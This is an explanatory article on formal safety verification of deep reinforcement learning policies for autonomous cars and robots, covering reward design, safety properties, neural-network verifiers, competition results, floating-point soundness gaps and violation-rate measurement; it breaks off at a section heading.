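# Formal safety verification of deep reinforcement learning policies for autonomous vehicles and robots before deployment

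## How a learned policy controls a machine, and what can be checked in advance

Formal safety verification of a deep reinforcement learning policy uses proof and calculation to check, before a vehicle or robot runs, whether the neural network that controls it can cause a situation its designers have ruled out. Engineers call this network the policy. Many times a second, it takes in what the machine observes, such as speeds and distances, and returns an action, such as a braking command. A training program adjusted thousands or millions of numbers inside the network until its behaviour scored well. The network contains those numbers rather than rules written by a person, so developers need a method other than reading it to find out what it will do in situations that training never produced.

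In a simple example, one car follows another on a straight road, and the policy sets the rear car's acceleration.

### Learning to follow a car

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, its surroundings change, and the training program uses a number called the reward to adjust the network's weights towards actions that led to higher total reward. The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

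For the car behind, a state lists the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, and an action is an acceleration command. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, which accounts for the fact that the lead driver may or may not brake. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value.

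Designers use the reward to specify the behavior they want. In the car-following task of *AEGIS* (2025), the policy receives positive reward while the car's time gap (distance to the lead car divided by the car's own speed) is between one and two seconds, and negative reward otherwise. Separate terms cover collisions, idling and arrival.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy of this kind in full. It is meant to save fuel by damping stop-and-go waves on a highway. The network receives the car's own speed, the lead car's speed, the gap between bumpers, a half-second of speed history and some information about traffic further ahead. It returns an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². Its four hidden layers of 64 units alone have more than 12,000 weights. To train it, the team replayed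 recorded drives from Interstate 24 in Tennessee, placed the learning car and 24 simulated human drivers behind the recorded car, and ran the simulation in 50-second pieces for about six hours on 90 processors.

The reward penalises fuel use, hard acceleration and gaps outside a permitted band, but it has no separate term for collisions. A few hand-written lines of code guard against those instead. When the estimated time to collision falls to six seconds, they make the car brake as hard as it is allowed to, whatever the network outputs. A component like this, which checks actions during operation and replaces unsafe ones, is called a runtime monitor.

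The plant model is the mathematical description of how the cars respond to an action, and the closed loop is the policy and the plant together. Each acceleration changes the gap, which is part of the next observation, so the policy partly determines the situations that arise later.

### Why a high average reward does not show safety

Training aims to maximize the average return, where the return is the sum of rewards over a run. This average can stay high even if the policy occasionally crashes. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points and a trip that ends in a crash loses 1,000. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips then averages 99.89 points, against 100 for one that never crashes, and a few thousand test trips may easily fail to distinguish the two. Under this reward, ten completed trips also offset one crash. A policy that crashes once in eleven trips averages zero, the same as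 a parked car, so any policy that crashes less often scores higher than staying parked.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how reward functions from the research literature trade crashes against progress. Of the nine that allowed the calculation, seven scored a drive that crashes halfway above a car that never leaves its parking space. By the paper's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would allow a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Newer reward functions may be stricter, but this is hard to tell from their weights. In *TreeIRL* (2025), the collision term has a weight of 10 and the speed term 0.1, but the speed term applies at every step and a collision happens only once, so the ratio alone does not determine how many crashes the total reward tolerates.

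Lenient rewards are defensible because, if the penalty for crashing is too large, a beginner policy may correctly learn never to move, and then it learns nothing else. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it as the driving improves. But a reward that designers tuned to make learning work is a poor measure of safety.

Checking decisions one at a time can miss failures that develop over several decisions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this with a cruise-control benchmark from the verification competition ARCH-COMP. The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and brakes at roughly 2 m/s². A small neural network controls the following car, which starts 79 to 100 m behind at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The gap must never fall below 10 m plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which comes to about 52 m at the start. The horizon of the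 guarantee, meaning the period it covers, is five seconds, divided into 50 steps of a tenth of a second.

If the network is replaced with a policy that only holds its speed, that policy still passes, because even from the worst starting point the gap after five seconds is around 67 m. It breaks the distance rule between six and seven seconds, and shortly after ten it hits the lead car if that car keeps braking. No single decision along the way looks bad. During the first five seconds, each step shortens a comfortably long gap by less than a metre. Marzari and colleagues point out more generally that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate safety as errors compound over a long run. The example is also a reason to read the time horizon of any guarantee first.

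### From a requirement in words to a safety property

A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. A program cannot check "keep a safe distance" until someone writes it as such a statement, and there are several ways to do so.

The most direct specification names a region of inputs and the outputs that the policy must not produce there. For a car following another, it might forbid any acceleration above zero whenever the gap is 15 to 20 m and the car is closing at 5 to 6 m/s. In the notation of Marzari and colleagues, f is the network, X is the input region and Y is the set of forbidden outputs, and a violation exists exactly when some x in X has f(x) in Y. Checking this doesn't require a plant model, since it concerns only what the network computes. However, a person has to know beforehand that speeding up is wrong everywhere in X, and a network that brakes far too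 gently still passes.

The distance rule of the cruise-control benchmark instead forbids states with a gap below 10 + 1.4 × own speed, and requires that no run from the permitted starting states ever enters them. This catches braking that is too gentle, because the gap eventually falls below the limit. Checking the rule requires a plant model, since only a model can link an acceleration now to a gap three seconds later.

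Requirements about order and timing need temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" (□) means that a condition holds at every moment from now on, and "eventually" (◇) means that it holds at some moment. "Until" (U) means that one condition holds up to the moment another becomes true, for instance that the car does not accelerate until the gap is back above its minimum. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that signal temporal logic applies these operators to real-valued measurements and time intervals. The benchmark's rule then becomes □[0,5] (gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed). Each formula also has a robustness value, which measures how far a run stays from violating it. For this rule, robustness is the smallest margin during the run, which is roughly 15 m for the speed-holding car over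 five seconds and negative over ten.

The choice of operator affects what can disprove a property. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates safety properties (a bad event never happens) from liveness properties (a good event happens eventually). One recorded run in which the gap to the lead car is too short disproves a safety property that requires a minimum gap. No finite recording can disprove the liveness property "the car eventually matches the lead car's speed", because the car might still do so after the recording ends. If the property adds a deadline, such as "within 30 seconds", a 30-second recording can disprove it.

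### Three questions a check can answer

Before deployment, engineers can check whether a policy can fail, where it fails, and how probable those failures are. A method built for one of these checks usually does the others badly or not at all.

A single counterexample, meaning a concrete input or run that breaks the property, proves that a failure exists. For the following car, that could be a run that starts 79 m behind the lead car and ends with a gap of 51 m when the minimum is 52 m. Proving that no failure exists requires an argument that covers infinitely many starting states, and no number of simulated drives can cover them all.

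Verifiers cannot check infinitely many behaviours one by one, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. For example, a tool might calculate that the gap after three seconds is between 60 and 95 m when it can only be between 66 and 90 m. If the over-approximation contains no forbidden states, no real run can reach one. This keeps the verifier sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe. If the over-approximation does contain forbidden states, the result is inconclusive, because perhaps only impossible behaviours reach them. Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on the cruise-control benchmark. Five certified the system as safe, including their own, which took half a second. The sixth, CROWN-Reach, reached no verdict.

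A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. For a network on its own, complete verifiers usually use branch and bound. The tool splits the input region into smaller pieces, calculates tighter ranges for each, and keeps splitting until every piece passes or one yields a counterexample, which can take a very long time.

Falsification searches for counterexamples without trying to prove that the system is safe. For example, it can try one pattern of lead-car braking after another in a simulator, favouring those that bring the robustness closer to zero. Any counterexample it finds is a real failure, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have missed a failure, and the search result alone is not enough to determine which.

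The people who repair a policy most need to know where it fails. They look for failure-prone regions, which are connected sets of states from which the policy acts unsafely or is likely to fail. An example is all gaps of 10 to 14 m with closing speeds of 9 to 12 m/s, if the network fails to brake there. They also look for unsafe transitions, the steps that enter a forbidden state or sharply raise the chance of reaching one. The step that makes a crash unavoidable usually comes before the crash itself. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows that, in a cruise-control model, an emergency stop can still prevent a collision as long as 2B × gap is at least the square of the relative speed, where B is the strongest available braking relative to the lead car. With B at 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car needs 10 m. If it is 10.5 m away and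 keeps closing at that speed for a tenth of a second, it makes an unsafe transition, because the gap is now 9.5 m and no later action can prevent a collision.

The probability of failure depends on how often each situation occurs, which doesn't matter for the other two questions. Corso and colleagues define it as the expected share of runs that break the property when disturbances, such as the lead driver's braking, follow a stated probability model. It differs from the violation rate, the share of a defined input region on which the policy chooses an unsafe action, though people sometimes confuse the two. If a policy acts unsafely on 2% of a region, its violation rate is 2% whether traffic enters that part every morning or almost never, but the policy is more dangerous in the first case.

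### What each kind of evidence needs

What a team can check depends largely on what it has access to. Proofs about a network require its weights, and Corso and colleagues regard networks with millions or billions of parameters as generally too large for such proofs, which leaves testing the network from outside. Proofs about the closed loop also require a plant model, and they hold only for that model. The cruise-control benchmark has no sensor noise and a lead car that always brakes in the same way, so its certificate does not cover a lead car that brakes four times as hard. Simulation requires less access, but its results also depend on a model of the world. Trials on the machine itself avoid that dependence but cover few situations. Teams may combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the machine is safe enough for a stated use.

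| Kind of evidence | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about single decisions | Network weights, an input region, forbidden outputs | A proof for the whole region, a counterexample, or in some methods a map of the unsafe inputs |
| Proof over a limited time | Network weights, plant model, starting states | A proof that no run enters a forbidden state within the horizon, or no verdict; some tools also return a counterexample |
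| Proof with no time limit | Usually network weights and a plant model, plus a set of states that the closed loop never leaves | A guarantee for all later times, within the model |
| Calculated probability | The policy or a simplified version of it, plant model with transition probabilities | A failure probability, or bounds on one |
| Simulated runs | A simulator; the network can stay a black box | Counterexamples, the likeliest failure, an estimated failure probability |
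| Hardware trials | The machine and a place to run it | Observed behaviour, including effects that the model left out |

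## Proofs about single decisions of the policy network

The most direct proof about a policy covers one decision at a time. It shows that no input x in a region X makes the policy's output f(x) fall in a forbidden set Y. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider its tools the most mature for verifying reinforcement learning.

Suppose a small robot measures distances with lidar, a laser scanner, and an obstacle stands directly ahead. Its policy scores three actions, y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. X contains the lidar readings for that scene, with each reading varying by up to a few centimetres to allow for sensor noise. Y contains the outputs in which no other action scores higher than forward, meaning y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂. If no reading in X leads to an output in Y, the robot never picks forward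 in that scene, as long as the noise stays within that range.

X and Y here consist of linear inequalities, which engineers can write in the standard VNN-LIB file format. General-purpose network verifiers read that format, so engineers can use them directly on a policy.

### Solving for an unsafe input

Most networks that verifiers can handle consist of layers of units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get a number z. It then usually applies a function called ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The sums are easy to handle because computers solve large systems of linear inequalities quickly. ReLU is harder because it has these two cases.

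One exact method uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. The solver receives a formula stating that the input lies in X, each unit computes its defined function, and the output lies in Y. It assumes a case (active or inactive) for one ReLU, then for another, checks whether the resulting linear inequalities still have a solution, and backtracks when they don't. If it finds a solution, it returns "SAT" (satisfiable) and the solution is a counterexample. If it rules out every case, it returns "UNSAT", which proves that X contains no unsafe input. The open-source verifier Marabou works this way.

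A second exact method hands the case distinction to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and requires of the unit's output a that

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, and a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

These inequalities force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0, so they encode ReLU exactly.

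Both methods are complete, but n units with two possible cases each allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many units have only one possible case because z stays positive (or negative) for every input in X. Finding these units requires bounds on z.

### Bounding the outputs

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. From the range of each input it calculates a range for each unit in the first layer, then for the second, and so on to the output. The resulting output range is an over-approximation, and it can relate to Y in three ways. Suppose Y forbids any acceleration above zero:

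- If the range is −2.5 to −0.4 m/s², it is disjoint from Y, and the policy is safe on all of X.
- If the range is 0.2 to 1.1 m/s², it lies wholly inside Y, and every input in X violates the property.
- If the range is −1.0 to 0.3 m/s², it overlaps Y only in part, and the property remains undecided.

Interval bounds can leave a property undecided even when it holds. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. The property holds because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. But each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put y in [0, 2], which is too wide to prove the property. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the interval calculation treats the two ReLU outputs as independent, although both depend on the same x.

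Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, so the slope of the lower bound can be chosen. Slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives the bound y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent, which is what the α in its name refers to, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In deeper networks, though, the gaps between the lines and the real curve add up from layer to layer, and even well-chosen slopes can leave a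 true property undecided.

### Splitting until the bounds decide

In the example, branch and bound makes the plain intervals tight enough to prove the property by splitting the range of x in two. For x in [−1, 0], the first ReLU returns 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the ReLUs swap roles and y has the same bounds. Therefore y stays below 1.5 on the whole range.

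Splitting can also show that a property is false, but slowly. If the limit were 0.9, the verifier would have to keep halving until it reached the piece from 0.9375 to 1, where y is entirely above the limit. A single test at x = 1 would give a counterexample. Many verifiers therefore search for a counterexample first, by following the network's gradient towards worse outputs, and attempt a proof only if they find none.

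The verifier can split either the input region or the cases of a ReLU unit. Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of 61 lidar distances gives more than 2 × 10¹⁸. With many inputs, splitting a ReLU usually works better. The verifier treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate problems, and the unit is linear in each, so it adds no error. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to its method of using these case assumptions when it computes bounds.

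Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries about 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2026, a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, settled 92 of the queries. Three verifiers that do split settled all 186. They also ran on a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

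### Why some queries take so long

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems, including 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

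A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) returns 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. One output subtracts all of these units from 1, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Fractional inputs such as a = b = c = 0.5 could also bring it to 1, so a second output adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier then searches for an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Any such input solves the 3-SAT problem, and a proof that none exists shows that the problem has no solution.

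Unless P = NP, no verifier can settle every query in time polynomial in the size of the network. This limit concerns the worst case, and real queries are often much easier. In 2026, four verifiers settled all 100 of the benchmark's 3-SAT networks, which have up to 100 variables. But hard queries do occur in practice. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 60,000 queries and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out, and on one network 14% did.

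### A parking policy checked with Marabou

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied Marabou to a policy that parks an Audi e-tron in the driving simulator CARLA (*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*). The network runs five times a second. It receives 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals, plus the four previous sets of readings, and returns throttle, brake, steering and reverse commands. The policy parks successfully in about 96% of attempts.

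The team took one moment from each of three successful runs: one with a parking slot between two cars, one with a car close behind, and one with two cars on the left. For each moment they wrote two sets of forbidden outputs, with thresholds found by trial in the simulator. Between the two parked cars, for example, the policy must not combine a throttle of at least 0.9 with almost no braking and a steering value of −0.75 or below (hard left). Marabou returned UNSAT for all six sets, so the policy produces none of the forbidden combinations in these three moments.

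This evidence is weaker than it looks because the queries appear to fix the input at a single recorded observation, and running the network once on that input gives the same answer as a solver. The paper leaves input ranges to future work. The forbidden sets also omit some unsafe actions. With a car close behind, one set covers reversing at a throttle of 0.05 to 0.5 and the other covers reversing at 0.75 or more, so a policy that reverses at 0.6 passes both checks.

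The noise experiments are more informative, though they are sampling and not proof. The team added random noise to the lidar readings and ran 1,000 trials for each test. In most cases, moderate noise made forbidden outputs more common. In one test with the two parked cars, 11% of trials produced hard acceleration to the left. Stronger noise usually reversed the trend because the policy increasingly left the car standing still, although its training had included no such noise. The paper attributes this behavior to the large collision penalties in training. The driver could take over once the car is stationary, but it's hard to say how far to rely on behavior that the policy wasn't trained to produce.

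Checking a real region would require varying all 305 lidar values at once, for instance by 2% each. Marabou accepts such queries, but input splitting would be infeasible with that many inputs. The result would depend on how many ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the region.

### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP gives each tool the same queries and equally expensive hardware. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result, which discourages guessing. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in July 2026 against twelve other tools, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Marabou did not enter in either year. Vibecheck came second in 2026, with no incorrect results in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University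 built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

Five of the 2026 benchmarks involve control:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Queries | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn, from five inputs | 186 | Three tools settled all: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft from generated camera images | 60 | Nine tools settled all |
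| cersyve | Combines a controller, its plant model and a safety certificate | 12 | Three tools settled all: six proofs, six counterexamples |
| LSNC-ReLU | Combines a drone controller with a network that imitates the drone's motion | 80 | Two tools settled all; the others proved none of the 68 true properties |
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls a car's distance to the car ahead | 50 | α,β-CROWN settled all; two other tools settled 49 |

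The best tools have become very good at verifying small control networks. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, each query took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles many of these queries in about two seconds. The choice of tool matters, as the drone benchmark shows. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples in cersyve but proved none of the six true properties.

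These networks are also small. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each and five inputs, and the drone benchmark has six inputs. The competition has no category for reinforcement learning, and its benchmark descriptions do not list reinforcement learning as the training method for any of the control networks. A policy with a similar structure should be about as easy to check, but one that reads camera images directly would be harder because the verifier has to cover every pixel. LinearizeNN avoids this problem by attaching an image generator to the controller, so the verifier has to cover only four numbers.

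Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of 2026, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a new entry, had 955, which its author attributes mainly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. This matters for safety because a false proof is much harder to notice than a faulty counterexample, which anyone can detect by running the network on it.

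One remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a smaller program can check. In the tiny network above, y = x when x is between 0 and 1, so a violation there would need 1.5 < y = x ≤ 1, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction of this kind, so the checker only needs to compute that sum. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker on this principle and proved it sound. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

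### When the deployed network computes something else

In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property received both a proof and a counterexample, yet the organisers penalised no one. This is probably because of a new rule. If a counterexample breaks the output limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers introduced the rule because computers round numbers, so an output that close to the limit can fall on either side depending on how the program calculates it.

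The same problem affects proofs about policies. A verifier usually analyzes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the car's computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the implementation gap.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples of how the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of operations and on the precision. In 64-bit arithmetic with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Similarly, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A network adds up thousands of terms, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

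The team then built networks to exploit this. They took a classifier for handwritten digits and added a unit that computes such a sum and flips the network's behaviour if the result changes. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked when it received ten at once. The team ran eight verifiers on these networks, including a predecessor of today's α,β-CROWN. All of them missed the trigger that depends on precision, and all missed the hardest of the three triggers that depend on order. (That last one never went off in any of the eight software and hardware set-ups that the team tried, but it could in principle.)

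A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail for the deployed network, which uses floating-point arithmetic. For a policy, this matters mainly if someone may have sabotaged the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for inputs that break the certificates of a verifier based on exact arithmetic. In three normally trained image classifiers, such inputs exist, but only for certificates that cover input changes of about two millionths or less. For the much larger changes that certificates usually cover, the search refuted none of the test images' certificates. After Murray planted huge constants in the networks that cancel out in exact arithmetic, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates.

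A team that trains its own policy can therefore probably allow for rounding errors with a small margin, for example by proving that the acceleration stays below −0.01 m/s² when the limit is zero. Rounding is a greater concern for a team that buys its policy from a supplier. In either case, the margin does not prove that rounding errors cannot push the acceleration past the limit.

Murray's own method does provide one, for a particular class of networks. The usual certificate compares the winning score with each rival score. If the lead is larger than L × ε, where L limits how fast the lead can change and ε is the largest allowed change in the input, the decision can't change. Murray adds to L × ε a second term that bounds the rounding error for every input within ε. At 64-bit precision, the extra term removed no certificates. At 32-bit precision, the share of test images with a correct and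 certified answer fell from 95.40% to 95.31% on handwritten digits, but from 35.95% to 27.52% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures are for the most accurate version of the method, which takes up to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

The method covers simple layered networks that choose the option with the highest score, as the lidar robot's policy does. A policy that returns an acceleration would need a different final check. The method also assumes that the computer follows the standard rounding rules, and Murray leaves hardware-specific shortcuts to future work.

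Szász and colleagues expect any solution to rest on strong assumptions of this kind. They argue that if the deployed computer always adds in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order and rounding is sound for that computer. Murray lists DeepPoly, an older bound-propagation tool, among the few verifiers that account for floating-point execution, yet Szász and colleagues fooled it. These are consistent because DeepPoly accounts for rounding, but not for every order of addition and precision that a deployment might use.

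Another approach is to verify the program that implements a network instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 neural network programs in C, each with a known verdict, to test general software verifiers. According to Murray, these verifiers have solved few of them, and the largest network has 170,000 parameters. Many control networks are smaller, so the approach may become practical for them first.

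### The plant and the steps after the first

Even a perfect proof about a single decision does not model the plant. Suppose a verifier proves the earlier rule that a car-following policy never speeds up when the gap is 15 to 20 m and the car is closing at 5 to 6 m/s. With the car 15 m behind the lead car and closing at 6 m/s, the policy brakes at 0.5 m/s², which satisfies the property. A tenth of a second later the gap is 14.4 m, which is outside X, so the proof no longer applies. If the policy keeps braking at that rate and the lead car holds its speed, the two cars collide after about 2.8 seconds.

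A stricter property could require braking of at least 1.2 m/s², which is just enough to stop the gap from closing within 15 m. But calculating that figure requires a plant model, even if only a very simple one, and the policy would also have to keep braking after the gap dropped below 15 m. Engineers could add more regions until they covered every gap and speed, but they would then need to show that obeying all of these rules together prevents a crash, which no verifier for single decisions does.

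A verifier can also find a counterexample that may never occur on the road. The parking policy reads five lidar frames that span one second, and a wide region around those readings includes sequences in which a wall jumps back and forth between frames. A single counterexample also does not show whether the policy fails on a small part of X or on most of it. Determining that requires methods that measure how much of X is unsafe.

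In their report on a closed-loop verification competition, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe VNN-COMP as focused on open-loop specifications, which are properties of the network without feedback from the plant. However, the cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks include a model of the plant in the network itself, so an ordinary verifier can check how one action changes the state. A separate mathematical argument must then extend the result from that single step to all later ones.

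## Measuring which inputs make the policy act unsafely

An ordinary verifier returns SAT whether a policy drives the lidar robot towards the obstacle for a tiny fraction of the readings in X or for half of them. Engineers also need to know the size of the unsafe part of X to compare policies, and its location to repair them.

In the notation of the previous section, the set of all violating inputs is

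Γ = {x in X : f(x) in Y},

which mathematicians call the preimage of Y. The violation rate is the volume of Γ divided by the volume of X. With two inputs, volume is simply area. If a car-following policy speeds up on a quarter of the rectangle with gaps of 15 to 20 m and closing speeds of 5 to 6 m/s, its violation rate there is 25%.

The rate depends on X as well as on the policy. If X also included gaps of 20 to 25 m, and the policy never sped up there, the same policy's rate would fall to 12.5%. Two policies' rates are therefore comparable only when X and Y are the same for both.

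### Policies with equal reward and unequal violation rates

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) introduced the violation rate and a tool called ProVe. ProVe combines interval bounds on the action scores with input splitting, and it continues after finding the first violation. For a rule such as "never turn left when an obstacle is close on the left", it keeps splitting undecided boxes of inputs, down to a minimum size, and adds up the volume of the boxes in which "left" always has the highest score.

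These interval bounds are loose, but a graphics processor can process many boxes at once. On 15 standard properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 for Neurify, an older tool with tighter bounds. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, so the rate it reports may be too high but should not be too low.

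The team applied ProVe to a small wheeled robot (TurtleBot3), an industrial arm (Panda) and aircraft collision avoidance. For the aircraft task, they picked six policies that earned the maximum reward but had very different violation rates on two rules, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. To estimate collisions, they compared each policy's decisions with the correct actions in an existing dataset of dangerous situations.

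| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The reward does not distinguish these policies, but two simple rules rank them correctly. Another network satisfies all 15 standard properties and still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%. The evidence is limited because there are only six policies, which the team selected for their spread of violation rates, and because the collision figures come from individual decisions rather than simulated flights.

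In the robot tasks, policies from early in training were fairly safe because they hardly moved. Safety then improved along with the success rate, but late in training it became unstable and fell overall as the policies found shorter, riskier paths. A team that keeps only the last policy, or the one with the highest reward, may therefore discard a safer version that performs equally well.

### Why exact counting is #P-hard

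In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) calculate the exact rate by using an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If a box contains both, they halve it and repeat the checks on each half.

Suppose the car-following policy speeds up exactly when the gap is above 17.5 m and the closing speed is below 5.5 m/s. The full rectangle contains both safe and unsafe inputs. Cutting it at a gap of 17.5 m leaves one half that is entirely safe. Cutting the other half at 5.5 m/s separates its unsafe inputs from its safe ones. After eight queries, we know that exactly 25% of the rectangle is unsafe and where that part is.

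The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs rarely lines up with the cuts, so the boxes along it keep splitting until they reach the chosen resolution. At a resolution of 1% of each input's range, the boundary runs through roughly a hundred boxes for a network with two inputs and roughly a hundred million for one with five. In the team's tests, the exact counter took over three hours for small networks with two inputs and produced no result within 24 hours for networks with five.

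A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty entirely, because the problem is #P-hard. The class NP contains problems that ask whether a solution exists, and #P contains the corresponding problems that ask how many there are. In the ReLU encoding of 3-SAT from the previous section, each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input, in which every variable is 0 or 1. A program that counts violating inputs could therefore also count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem, which is as hard as any problem in #P. (Isolated points have no volume, so the proof assumes that inputs take finitely many values, as they do on a digital computer.)

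Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an estimate within a constant factor of the true count. Such an algorithm could tell whether the count is zero, and so could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Estimating the rate to within a fixed number of percentage points is much easier. A million random inputs give an estimate within about 0.16 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Marzari and colleagues instead proposed CountingProVe, which repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps one part at random, then counts the violations exactly in the small region that remains and scales the result up. For one ACAS Xu network and property, it took four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. In a later paper, the same group drew a million random inputs for that network and property in 0.6 seconds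 and found a rate of 0.75%.

Random sampling is therefore the obvious choice for a team that needs only the violation rate, unless violations are so rare that a million samples might miss them. But sampling alone does not give the boundaries of the unsafe regions.

### Mapping the violating inputs with proofs

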